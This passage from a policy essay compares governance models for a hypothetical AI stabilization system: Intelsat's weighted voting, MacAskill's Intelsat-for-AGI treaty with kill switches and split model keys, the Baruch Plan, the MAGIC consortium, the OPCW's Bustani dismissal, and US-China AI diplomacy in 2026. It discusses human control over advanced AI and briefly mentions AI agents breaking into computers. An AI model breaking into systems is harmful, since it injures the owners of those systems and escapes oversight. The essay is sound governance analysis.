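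Foreign governments could protest, impose sanctions or threaten force, but they would have no formal say. The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI, which lets China raise objections but gives it no vote. The system would also have no legal authority outside the United States, where much of its work would take place. If a Chinese military laboratory were training a dangerous model, the system would be meant to stop it, and China would probably treat the attempt as an act of war.

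## A coalition of states with weighted votes: Intelsat and the proposals modeled on it

Foreign governments would have a formal say if several states owned the system together. Intelsat, a consortium that owned and ran a worldwide network of communications satellites, is a precedent for sharing an important technology this way. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and much of Western Europe founded it in 1964. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which suggests Intelsat as a model for an international project to build AGI.

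The United States could have built the satellite network alone. It was well ahead of its allies, and an American company had ordered the first satellite before those allies signed any agreement. But the government wanted a Cold War propaganda victory, and a network imposed by Washington would have been a weak one. It also wanted to reach poor countries, which AT&T, a telephone company with its own satellite plans, had little commercial reason to serve. And other countries had to build ground stations, or at least permit them. The leading state therefore shared control in return for things it could not easily get by itself.

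### Comsat's two jobs

The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains Intelsat's founding rules. Members owned the satellites in undivided shares, so a country with a 2 percent share owned 2 percent of every satellite rather than any particular one. This arrangement would suit a trained neural network better than the space station's division into national modules. But it gives the partners only legal ownership, and someone still has to control the system itself.

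Comsat, a private company that Congress had created in 1962, operated Intelsat's system. The US president appointed three of Comsat's 15 directors. It also signed for the United States and held a 61 percent share. (Forethought gives 60.1 percent, apparently by mistake.) Britain had 8.4 percent, France and West Germany 6.1 percent each, and the Vatican 0.05 percent. Each member paid its share of the costs and had the same share of the votes on the supervising committee.

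Comsat, the operator, therefore cast most of the votes on the committee that supervised it. The committee could not dismiss Comsat, because the treaty named it as manager and contained no procedure for replacing it.

The partners could monitor Comsat's work as operator and refuse it money. Comsat had to give committee members the information they needed to do their job, and members could inspect its books. It needed the committee's approval for each contract above $500,000, and it could not set its own management fee without its partners' votes. The partners had less power after a failure, because the treaty protected Comsat from claims by other members if a satellite broke down. That protection is tolerable for a telephone service, but the partners in a stabilization system would have much more to lose from an operator's mistake and would presumably want the power to replace the operator.

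Comsat's authority to act for its partners was somewhat vague. It signed standard agreements with users on behalf of the whole consortium. During the talks on Intelsat's future, the *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) recommended that anyone acting continuously for Intelsat have a written instrument, such as an agency agreement. States sharing a powerful AI would need at least a written instrument of this kind before the operator first switched it on.

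### What the allies could block

A simple majority decided ordinary matters, so Comsat could win those votes alone as long as partners with at least 8.5 percent attended. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the choice of satellite, the main budgets, the charges to users, large contracts and launches, needed votes totaling at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share. This gave the United States a veto. The Europeans also had one if they voted together, because Comsat needed 12.5 points from other members, and Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them.

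For some decisions about the first satellites, however, the margin dropped from 12.5 to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement, and those three countries together had exactly 8.5. Europe could delay the early network for two months but could not stop it if all three sided with Washington. A waiting period like this might work well for launching a stabilization system, because it would give doubters time to examine the proof, but it would be useless for an emergency stop.

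Forethought reports that Intelsat made most of its decisions unanimously. The partners may have generally agreed, or they may have objected only when they thought they could win the vote.

### The permanent agreements

The founders called these arrangements interim. Europe accepted them on condition that all parties would renegotiate them later, when it expected the American lead to be smaller. The American negotiators also expected their lead to shrink and tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

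The interim arrangements lasted three years longer than planned. The treaty set January 1, 1970 as the target for permanent arrangements but kept the interim rules in force until the new ones were ready. Negotiators finished in 1971, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. Until then, Comsat ran the network on terms that everyone had meant to replace. The side that benefits from temporary rules has a reason to negotiate slowly, and a coalition running a stabilization system would have the same problem unless the operator's authority actually ended on the scheduled date.

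The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) shows how much the allies gained by waiting. No member of the new board of governors could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, and the board divided any excess equally among the others. Substantive decisions now needed support from either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, whatever their shares. The United States could no longer win a vote alone, and it needed three other governors to join it in blocking a decision.

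Small countries also gained. Each state had one vote in a new assembly, and up to five governors could represent groups of members otherwise too small to qualify for the board.

Comsat lost its permanent place as manager but stayed for another six years under contract. A director general, whom the board could dismiss for cause, had to take office by the end of 1976 and supervise Comsat until the contract ended in 1979. This handover may be the most useful part of Intelsat's history for anyone planning a stabilization system, because the new management had about two years to learn the work while Comsat was still doing it, and the satellites kept running throughout. But the handover depended on Comsat's willingness to leave, and an operator that controlled the world's computers might be harder to remove.

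### Joining, leaving and selling up

Any member of the International Telecommunication Union, the body that coordinates radio frequencies, could join Intelsat. During the interim period, the committee set the financial terms, and newcomers together could hold at most 17 percent of the votes. Everyone else's share shrank in proportion as newcomers joined, but the United States could fall no lower than about 50.6 percent.

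A member could leave easily by giving three months' notice and paying what it owed, including its part of the cost of existing contracts. The government in Taiwan, which held China's place, gave notice in September 1976 and had left by December. Beijing joined the following August. A country that left could still send calls by cable and could build its own satellites. Under the permanent agreements, members were to consult Intelsat before setting up a separate system, but Intelsat could only make recommendations.

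The permanent agreements had no time limit, according to a document of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, but in practice they lasted until governments lost interest. Regional satellites began to compete with Intelsat in the 1980s, and fiber-optic cables followed in the 1990s. After the Cold War, the United States cared less about winning over poor countries with telephone service. Intelsat transferred five satellites to a new Dutch company in 1998 and became a private company itself in 2001.

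This was an orderly succession and a reasonable ending for a telephone network. The members could let the mission lapse because others were now doing the job. Members of a stabilization coalition might also lose interest or tire of paying, but if the acute risk continued, they could not count on others to do the job. Selling the system to investors would then bring back the difficulties of company ownership, when the governments had just shown they no longer wanted to be involved.

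### Forethought's plan for AGI

The 2025 report did not propose specific members or voting shares. MacAskill proposed both in January 2026, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. He wrote that many of the details were surely wrong, but he hoped a concrete plan would be easier to criticize.

His "Intelsat for AGI" would build AGI and eventually systems far beyond human ability. It is not a plan for a guaranteed-safe system, and the treaty would require extensive testing where Dalrymple would require proof. But it shares some of the purpose of a guaranteed-safe system. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. Without competitors, the project could slow down at dangerous moments and forbid dangerous uses.

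The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four make essential parts of the equipment and materials for advanced chips. The United States would have 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages. Companies could buy equity but would not get votes.

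| | Intelsat from 1964 | Intelsat from 1973 | MacAskill's AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share of votes | 61%, United States | No governor above 40% | 52%, United States |
| Ordinary decisions | Simple majority | Same rule as major decisions | Simple majority |
| Major decisions | Largest member's share plus 12.5 points | Four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all governors but three | Two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders |
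| Operator | Comsat, named in the treaty | Comsat under contract until 1979, then Intelsat's own management | One or more AI companies under contract |
| Leaving | Three months' notice | Three months' notice | No rule |
| End | When permanent agreements take effect | None set | New arrangements within five years of AGI, and by 2045 at the latest |

Choosing the company, setting limits on the AI's goals and deciding when to deploy a model would all be major decisions. The United States could block any of them, and so could any four other founders together. This is an improvement on the American system, in which the allies could block nothing. The coalition would both approve the specification and authorize the launch, and a company would operate the system under contract. The United States would decide day-to-day matters.

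The draft treaty is less protective than the plan it accompanies, because it requires two-thirds of the votes for a major decision but leaves out the founders' consent. If companies bought all of the equity for sale, and only equity with voting rights counted, the American share of the votes would rise from 52 to almost 68 percent, enough for the United States to make major decisions alone.

Half of the project's computers would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If engineers could make it work, the project would also encrypt the model and give each founding country a part, so that unlocking it would require two-thirds of them.

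MacAskill suspects that the United States would refuse the kill switches. He mentions a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. A partner that thought the United States was cheating could then destroy its own chips but not the American ones.

### What the United States would get for its concessions

Under the plan, the United States would accept foreign vetoes on major decisions, put half of the computers abroad and give up sole possession of the model. In return, it would get most of the control over a near-monopoly on AGI. It would also share the cost, which Forethought expects to be enormous. On current trends, the largest training run would cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and the project is supposed to train models several times larger than companies otherwise would. American firms would get priority access to the best chips.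 Foreign engineers who were nervous about helping one country become dominant might be more willing to work on a shared project.

The allies could also apply pressure. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it could threaten to withhold the machines or sell them to China. Other governments could close their markets or forbid their citizens to work on American AI. MacAskill even includes threats to attack data centers among the options. He admits that governments would not do anything close to this today, but he thinks they would behave differently if they believed that AGI was close and that whoever built it first could leave them powerless.

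That seems plausible, though fear could just as well have the opposite effect. A president who believed AGI was a year away might not want to spend that year negotiating. Intelsat took two years from the American law to the signing, which Hadshar and MacAskill consider fast.

MacAskill has also become less sure that anyone should start such a project. He now thinks it more likely that AI will improve less explosively and that companies will make their systems safe for ordinary commercial reasons. If he is right, the case for putting all the work in one place is weaker.

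### Several laboratories, or an agreement between rivals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, proposed a looser coalition in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2023, in which a multilateral network of laboratories would develop defenses against rogue AI. This is closer to the purpose of a stabilization system than MacAskill's project is. It also partly solves a problem that OpenAI and Anthropic have left open, because if one laboratory failed or fell into the wrong hands, others would have the skill to carry on. The drawback is that each additional laboratory with a powerful model is another place from which someone could steal it.

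Neither arrangement needs the leading state's worst rival as a member. Haydn Belfield, who writes about AI and international security, considered the rival's position. He imagined a government that becomes more than 75 percent confident that another state will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. It could accept this, or it could threaten sanctions, sabotage or worse. Belfield thought that great powers rarely accept such developments quietly and that threats can escalate. He preferred an agreement before deployment that would forbid using the system until it was provably aligned and settle what it could be used for.

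A guaranteed-safe system would fit the first clause very well, but the second is harder to meet. Medical research would be uncontroversial, but Belfield expected governments to object even to an AI whose goal was to prevent global catastrophes, because it would affect their armed forces and their sovereignty. Preventing such catastrophes is the entire purpose of a stabilization system. He suggested that the parties settle at least some of these questions before launch, in a "short reflection", and leave the larger ones for later.

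The states could monitor each other's chips and data centers, or build machines that start only when both sides give permission, without owning anything together. Belfield was not sure that any of this would be enough to make promises believable. Dalrymple's model of when rivals cooperate does not settle this either, since it assumes that the losing side will get its share.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead an alliance to halt all work on superintelligence. It compares this alliance to wartime alliances between enemies. Britain and the Soviet Union fought together against Hitler, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan.

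These examples are encouraging about how quickly enemies can start cooperating, but not about how long they will continue. MIRI accepts that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. A successful stabilization system would make this problem worse, because after ten quiet years the danger would seem smaller and the old rivalry just as strong. MIRI proposes planning the aftermath while the alliance still holds, as the Allies did when they designed the postwar financial system at Bretton Woods during the war. The halt is supposed to buy time for research that would allow the halt to end.

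### If the leading state ignores its partners

The United States might accept foreign votes in MacAskill's project while it needs foreign chips, then disregard them afterward. He proposes the kill switches and the divided model to guard against this. He also expects coalitions of democracies to be safer than a single democracy, because each member fears the others and will insist on checks.

Intelsat offers only limited reassurance that a leading state would later accept a smaller role. The United States, its biggest member, did so in 1973, but by then its allies' technology was improving and it had already made the early choices it cared about most. With AGI, the leader might instead grow stronger every year. Forethought concedes that the United States may then be less willing to trade later influence for control now.

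The allies' best leverage would also shrink. Their threat to stop deliveries of ASML's machines would be much weaker once the United States had enough chips or could make them at home. Yet MacAskill's interim treaty postpones the permanent terms until as much as five years after AGI exists, when the United States might no longer need its partners. The partners would do better to settle the permanent terms first, even though that would mean giving up the speed that made Intelsat attractive.

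### The states outside

The nine founding states have about 9 percent of the world's population. MacAskill calls the group unrepresentative and unjust to most of humanity, but defends it as perhaps the only arrangement the United States would accept.

MacAskill would mainly use incentives to win over countries outside the coalition. A country that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to approved ones, a share of the equity, and a promise that the members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. China could join, though not as a founder, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make this easier for Beijing. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, could invest under the name Chinese Taipei.

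This offer is more generous than an American system's would be. But the members would decide who was in good standing, and the promise about sovereignty would cover only countries that had already stopped. A Chinese government with a strong AI program could easily see the offer as an ultimatum from a hostile bloc. Forethought lists racing or conflict with China as a drawback of leaving China out.

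The Soviet Union faced a similar choice over Intelsat. The United States had kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, partly for fear of Soviet delay and partly because it expected poor countries to demand one vote for each state. The Soviet Union proposed a rival network, Intersputnik, which stayed small and did little harm. A rival AI project without adequate safeguards, however, might cause the catastrophe that the coalition was meant to prevent, even if the coalition ran its own system well.

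Including China from the start would address the risk from the most dangerous outsider, but it would slow the talks and make members trust each other much less with secrets. It would also do little for India, Nigeria or Brazil, which could end up under a system that two great powers had designed to suit each other.

### Leaving a system that is already running

MacAskill's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Suppose South Korea decided, three years after launch, that the project had become an instrument of American policy. It could give up its votes and profits, but the AI would still shape the world in which it trades and defends itself. If it began to train its own frontier models, it would lose its good standing, and with it access to the project's models and to AI-related trade.

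The other members would also have reason to worry, because a departing founder might take its part of the encrypted model and any computers it hosted. If four of the nine left, the rest could fall short of the two-thirds needed to unlock the model. A walkout could therefore shut down a stabilization system as a vote to stop would, but without a backup in place.

Forethought replies that the project should avoid locking in major decisions where it can, and that an interim treaty gives everyone another chance to negotiate. Renegotiating helps members who want better terms more than members who want to leave. A partial remedy would be to include a right to leave in the first treaty, with a notice period long enough to replace the departing member's computers and a duty to hand back its part of the model. Even then, a former member would still be affected by the system's decisions after losing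 its vote on them.

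## An international agency that owns and operates the system: the Baruch Plan and later proposals

An agency open to every government could give a formal say to countries that are not among MacAskill's nine founders. The United States proposed such an agency for atomic energy in 1946, when no other country had the bomb. Under the proposal, known as the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous atomic plant. This makes the plan the closest precedent for an agency that owns and runs a stabilization system.

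### Why inspection seemed too weak

In January 1946, the UN General Assembly used its first resolution to create an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to control the technology. Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, asked a panel of consultants to prepare his government's position. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the panel, and Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, contributed many of its ideas. The panel finished the Acheson-Lilienthal report in March.

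The consultants first considered leaving atomic plants in national hands and sending inspectors, but decided that this would fail. The same materials and much of the same equipment can be used to produce either electricity or bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what each owner intended. The consultants also doubted that good scientists would want to spend their careers as policemen, and mediocre ones might miss a clever evasion.

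They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium and thorium mines, the enrichment plants, and the reactors that make plutonium. Governments and companies could do safer work under license, such as medical research. The agency's exclusive ownership would make inspection much easier, because any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. Similarly, if only one agency may train AI models above a certain size, an inspector who finds a training run above that size anywhere else does not have to determine what the model is for.

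The consultants also planned for the possibility that a government would seize the plants on its territory. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no government could seize most of them. A seizure would also be an obvious warning to other countries, which would have time to respond while the offender built its bombs. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would have relied on openness and cooperation between Washington and Moscow rather than on immediate punishment.

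### What Baruch added

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, which Williams (2005) calls revolutionary. On June 14, 1946, Baruch told the commission that it had to make "a choice between the quick and the dead." He kept the Authority but let it manage some dangerous activities without owning them. He also added swift and certain punishment for any state that built a bomb, seized one of the Authority's plants or obstructed its work, and no state could veto that punishment.

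Baruch proposed removing the UN Security Council veto only for punishing violations of the treaty. The council's five permanent members (then the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) can each block its decisions, and they were also among the states most likely to build bombs. If each could veto its own punishment, the treaty would restrain only weaker states.

Acheson thought the change would not strengthen the treaty and would give the Soviet Union a reason to refuse it. Punishing a great power that had secretly armed itself would mean war, and governments prepared to fight that war would not need the Council's permission. He was probably right about atomic weapons. But an agency with a stabilization system might be able to shut down an offender's data centers without a war, so a rule about who can block a penalty would matter more in practice.

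### Who would disarm first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a different plan five days later. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Controls would follow. Baruch's plan required working controls before the United States stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had.

Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the American proposal, foreign officials would survey Soviet uranium and enter Soviet plants while the United States kept its weapons. The Soviet proposal would have the United States give up its weapons before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The American military tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the talks.

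Gromyko refused to give up the veto. The United States could usually count on a majority in the UN, so the Soviet government expected it to control the Authority, which would have the right to run part of Soviet industry. Stalin already had a bomb project and might have rejected any version of the plan.

Baruch pressed for a vote before the commission's membership changed in the new year. On December 30, 1946, ten members voted for his plan, none voted against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union used its veto in 1948. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957, as *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) recounts.

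A stabilization system would raise the same problem of sequence. The leading state would want its rivals to open their data centers before it handed its model to an agency. Its rivals would want the handover to come first, because they would have little leverage once they stopped training. A proof certificate would not show them whether the leader had kept another model for itself.

### Lessons, and where AI differs

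Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about governing powerful technologies. They found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but the support can be tenuous and cynical. A government can safely endorse a generous plan if it expects its rival to refuse. They also expect secrecy to matter greatly. In mid-1946 the United States had only about nine bombs, and few of the officials negotiating over them knew the number.

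Some differences between nuclear weapons and AI make an AI agency harder to create. The 1946 consultants wanted to control uranium, a scarce ore. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he thought it lacked good uranium, but it took only four. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck today but may be less reliable, because programmers keep finding ways to do more with fewer of them. Unlike uranium, AI software can also be downloaded.

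The governments of 1946 also owned their atomic projects and could have transferred them by treaty, whereas private companies own today's leading AI models. By 1946, everyone had seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a compilation of extracts, warns that future technologies may cause no such visible harm before governments try to control them. The AI break-ins of 2026 were alarming, but they caused nothing like the destruction of Hiroshima.

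For an operator, the most important difference between a reactor and a stabilization system is how soon a government could use it after seizing it. In 1946, a government that seized a reactor would still have had to extract plutonium and build a bomb, which would have given other countries time to respond. A government could try to use a running stabilization system on the day it seized it. Spreading the facilities among many countries would not help much, since one complete copy of the model and enough computers would be sufficient.

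### The Multinational AGI Consortium

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose an agency for AI much like Baruch's Authority. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban everyone else from training runs that use more than a set amount of computing. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps), a tenth of the level above which the European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk.

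National governments would enforce the ban by requiring cloud-computing companies to refuse larger training runs, checking one another's compliance, and denying advanced chips to countries that stayed out or cheated. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue as before.

Hausenloy and colleagues admit that computing power may become a poor measure of what a model can do, and they would lower the threshold as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a threshold of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 10²¹ within ten years to cover the same models. Governments would have to watch a growing number of computers.

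Researchers at MAGIC would first try to build provably safe systems as capable as existing models, and would move to more capable ones only if they succeeded. If they could not prove a system safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues mention Drexler's open agency model as one candidate design. MAGIC could therefore plausibly build a stabilization system, although the ban would already achieve much of what that system is meant to do. The system would be most useful where the ban failed, for instance in a country that had refused to join.

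Any state could become a member. The United States and China might lead the project with a few supporters, but they would have to promise early on that all other states could join. MAGIC would share its results with its members, starting with scientific discoveries, which cost almost nothing to copy. If it later produced AI that could do much of the world's work, members would also share the profits.

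Hausenloy and colleagues want many countries to join the ban but would limit who takes part in the most sensitive research. Scientists would work in separate compartments at a guarded site, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. A member country such as Kenya would have to enforce the ban at home and trust a laboratory that its citizens might never enter.

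Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule, and they set aside whether governments would agree to the ban. In Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023), MAGIC would give the world democratic oversight of advanced AI, and innovation would go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" had found it safe. This wording leaves open what would happen if the experts were satisfied but half of the leaders were not.

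### Operators and inspectors

Most treaty proposals are more modest than MAGIC. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and then presents its own. This treaty would require developers above a computing threshold to pass audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

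Companies would still build and run the models, so the institutes could block a launch but would have no system of their own. Their power would depend on how many of them had to agree. If a pause required every institute's consent, the American institute could block it to protect American companies. If one institute could order a pause alone, officials in Paris could stop a laboratory in California, so the United States would be unlikely to sign.

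| Body | Would it operate the dangerous technology? | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority (1946 plan) | Yes, in mines, plants and reactors | Its own inspectors |
| IAEA (since 1957) | No | Its inspectors, who can report violations to the Security Council |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (since 1997) | No | Its inspectors |
| MAGIC (2023 proposal) | Yes, as the only advanced AI laboratory | Member states, which check one another |
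| Network of AI safety institutes (2025 proposal) | No | The institutes, which can pause development |

Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed combine the two approaches. National regulators would oversee models above a lower threshold, a joint international laboratory would have sole charge of those above a higher one, and in some versions nobody could build models above a third threshold. Most of these proposals would also revise the thresholds periodically. Under Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise them.

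The proposals also differ over the burden of proof. Luca Righetti, a researcher, recommends designing tests that would convince policymakers beyond doubt that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to show that a model is safe. When the evidence is ambiguous, as it usually is, development would continue under Righetti's approach but stop under Miotti and Wasil's. Their rule would be very strict for ordinary AI, because present tests cannot certify that a model is safe, as Britain's AI Security Institute has acknowledged, but a guaranteed-safe system would come with the kind of evidence they ask for.

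### What the Security Council would change

If governments placed the agency under the Security Council, its authorization would have more legal force than any other candidate's. The Council's decisions on threats to peace can bind all 193 UN members, so it could authorize the system to act in a country that had never joined the agency. Neither the United States nor a coalition of nine could lawfully do that alone.

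The Council needs nine votes out of 15 for such a decision, and any of the five permanent members can block it by voting no. Russia, which has a small AI industry, would have as much power to block a launch as the United States or China. India, the world's most populous country, would have a vote only while it held a temporary seat.

Permanent members use their veto against monitoring they dislike. In March 2024, 13 members of the Council voted to renew the panel of experts that tracked violations of the UN's sanctions on North Korea. China abstained and Russia vetoed the renewal, which ended the panel's mandate. If a stabilization system needed the Council's approval for each new term, a permanent member could block its renewal in the same way, perhaps because the system had just detected a forbidden project in that member's territory.

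Baruch's worry about the veto would also return. The UN Charter requires a state to abstain from Security Council votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, but not from votes on enforcement. If the Council supervised the agency and a permanent member seized the machines, that member could veto any order to give them back.

Governments could instead set up the agency by its own treaty, with an assembly in which no state has a veto. The agency would have authority only over the states that joined. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons works this way, but a powerful state can still have a lot of influence over it. In 2002, its members voted to remove its director-general after the United States pushed for his dismissal.

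### The removal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects military sites and chemical plants in its member states. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was its first director-general. In May 2000, a year before his first term ended, the members reappointed him by acclamation. By early 2002 the United States wanted him removed.

*Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports that the United States accused Bustani of mismanaging money and trying to get rid of his Australian deputy, John Gee. It also objected to his offer of inspectors for work in Iraq, where the UN already had its own arrangements. According to the Sun Journal, a former deputy of John Bolton, the American official who confronted Bustani, said Bolton felt Bustani "had to go" particularly because of the plan to send inspectors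 to Baghdad. Inspections there might have weakened the American case for war.

The United States first asked the OPCW's Executive Council to call for Bustani's resignation. The Council voted 17 to 5 in favor with 18 abstentions, but the motion failed because it needed two-thirds of all the Council's members. The United States then requested a special session of all the member states, where a decision needed only two-thirds of those who voted yes or no. On April 22, 48 states voted to dismiss Bustani, 7 voted against, and 43 abstained. The 48 made up 87 percent of the yes and no votes but only about a third of the membership, so the motion would have failed under the Executive Council's rule. Russia and China both voted against the dismissal, which either could have vetoed in the Security Council.

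Money probably helped the United States remove Bustani. It paid 22 percent of the OPCW's budget, and an OPCW official told Brugger that the United States had hinted it would withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. The organization was already so short of funds that it expected to carry out only 55 percent of its planned inspections that year. Bustani blamed an inadequate budget, which he said the United States had imposed.

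The treaty had no procedure for removing a director-general. The OPCW's legal adviser had concluded that members could not end a term early, in an opinion that Bustani circulated as OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002). Bustani complained to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. In *Judgment No. 2232* (July 2003), the tribunal found the dismissal unlawful and awarded him his remaining salary and 50,000 euros. He did not ask for his job back, which Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina had already held for about a year.

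The judges reasoned that officials who can lose their jobs at any moment are vulnerable to political pressure. They accepted that members could dismiss an agency's head for grave misconduct, but only after an independent and impartial body had heard the defense.

Making dismissal difficult protects a good director. Suppose the director of a stabilization agency refused to overlook violations at a military laboratory in a country that paid a fifth of the agency's budget. If that country could arrange a dismissal within three months, the next director would probably be more accommodating and leave such violations out of reports, even though the specification had not changed.

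The judges' requirements could also protect a very bad director. Members might discover that the director had hidden a failure in the world model or had secretly let one government change the specification. A hearing could take months, during which the director would still control a system with access to the world's computers. Members of an agency that only inspects can tolerate that delay, but the treaty for an operating agency would need a way to suspend the director within hours, put a previously chosen deputy in charge, and hold the hearing afterward. A small number of states could be enough to suspend the director if the suspension lapsed quickly without the hearing body's support.

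Dismissing an agency's head also tests its rules of succession. The deputy whom Bustani had tried to remove, Gee, was next in line to lead the OPCW. The members asked the Executive Council to recommend a new director-general by June 10 (OPCW 2002) and chose Pfirter on July 25 (Gordon 2002, *New OPCW Head Appointed*). Inspections could continue under a deputy for three months, but a stabilization agency could face an emergency at any time during that period.

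### Holding the agency itself to account

Governments could dismiss the agency's head and withhold its funding, but people harmed by the agency would have far fewer options. International organizations usually have immunity from national courts. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and close to 10,000 people died. When victims sued in New York, American judges dismissed the case because of the UN's immunity. A hospital that lost power because of a stabilization system would face the same obstacle unless the treaty created a court for such claims, with access to the agency's records and a fund to pay damages.

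Member states would also find it hard to judge the agency's work. If the agency were the only body with advanced AI, most of the people able to check its world model would be on its staff. MAGIC's rules would make this worse by stopping departing scientists from doing similar work elsewhere. Members could keep a second team of experts outside the agency, with full access to the proof and no part in running the system, but they would have to keep paying for it, even when quiet years made cuts tempting.

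An agency handles succession better than a company or a president. It does not go bankrupt in the ordinary way, and an election in one country does not replace its leadership. International bodies have also handed over to successors. The League of Nations voted to dissolve itself in April 1946 and transferred its buildings, archives and other assets to the UN. But governments had already set up the UN by then, and the League was not running anything that could be dangerous to interrupt.

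### What exists at the end of 2026

No international body operates or inspects advanced AI. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel to assess evidence on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments to discuss it. Neither can license a model or order anyone to stop.

In November 2026, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reported that the organizers did not intend to adopt a treaty or binding rules. The UN's technology envoy said a future framework should help each country build its own ways of assessing and managing risk, and counted about 500 teams in rich countries that can respond to AI incidents and six in the poorest. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reported that Secretary-General António Guterres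 called on governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

Separately, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their White House summit in September to hold a regular dialogue about AI and set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. An AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason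 to use the channel. These agreements are a useful start, but the channel would only inform governments about dangerous systems, without giving them any power over those systems.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had taken steps to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips days before the meeting.

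In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority and the Soviet Union refused. Now the leading power's position and its rival's have partly reversed. China's foreign ministry wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, though that is a much smaller commitment than letting foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. An agency that owned and ran a stabilization system would need American models and chips, and probably American money, but for now Trump has ruled out even much weaker arrangements. He and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

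## How voting rules and expiry dates decide who holds a veto

If governments set up neither a coalition nor an agency, every company or government that learns to build a stabilization system can decide for itself whether to launch it. This is in effect a voting rule under which one yes vote is enough. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) why such a rule leads to bad launches even when everyone means well.

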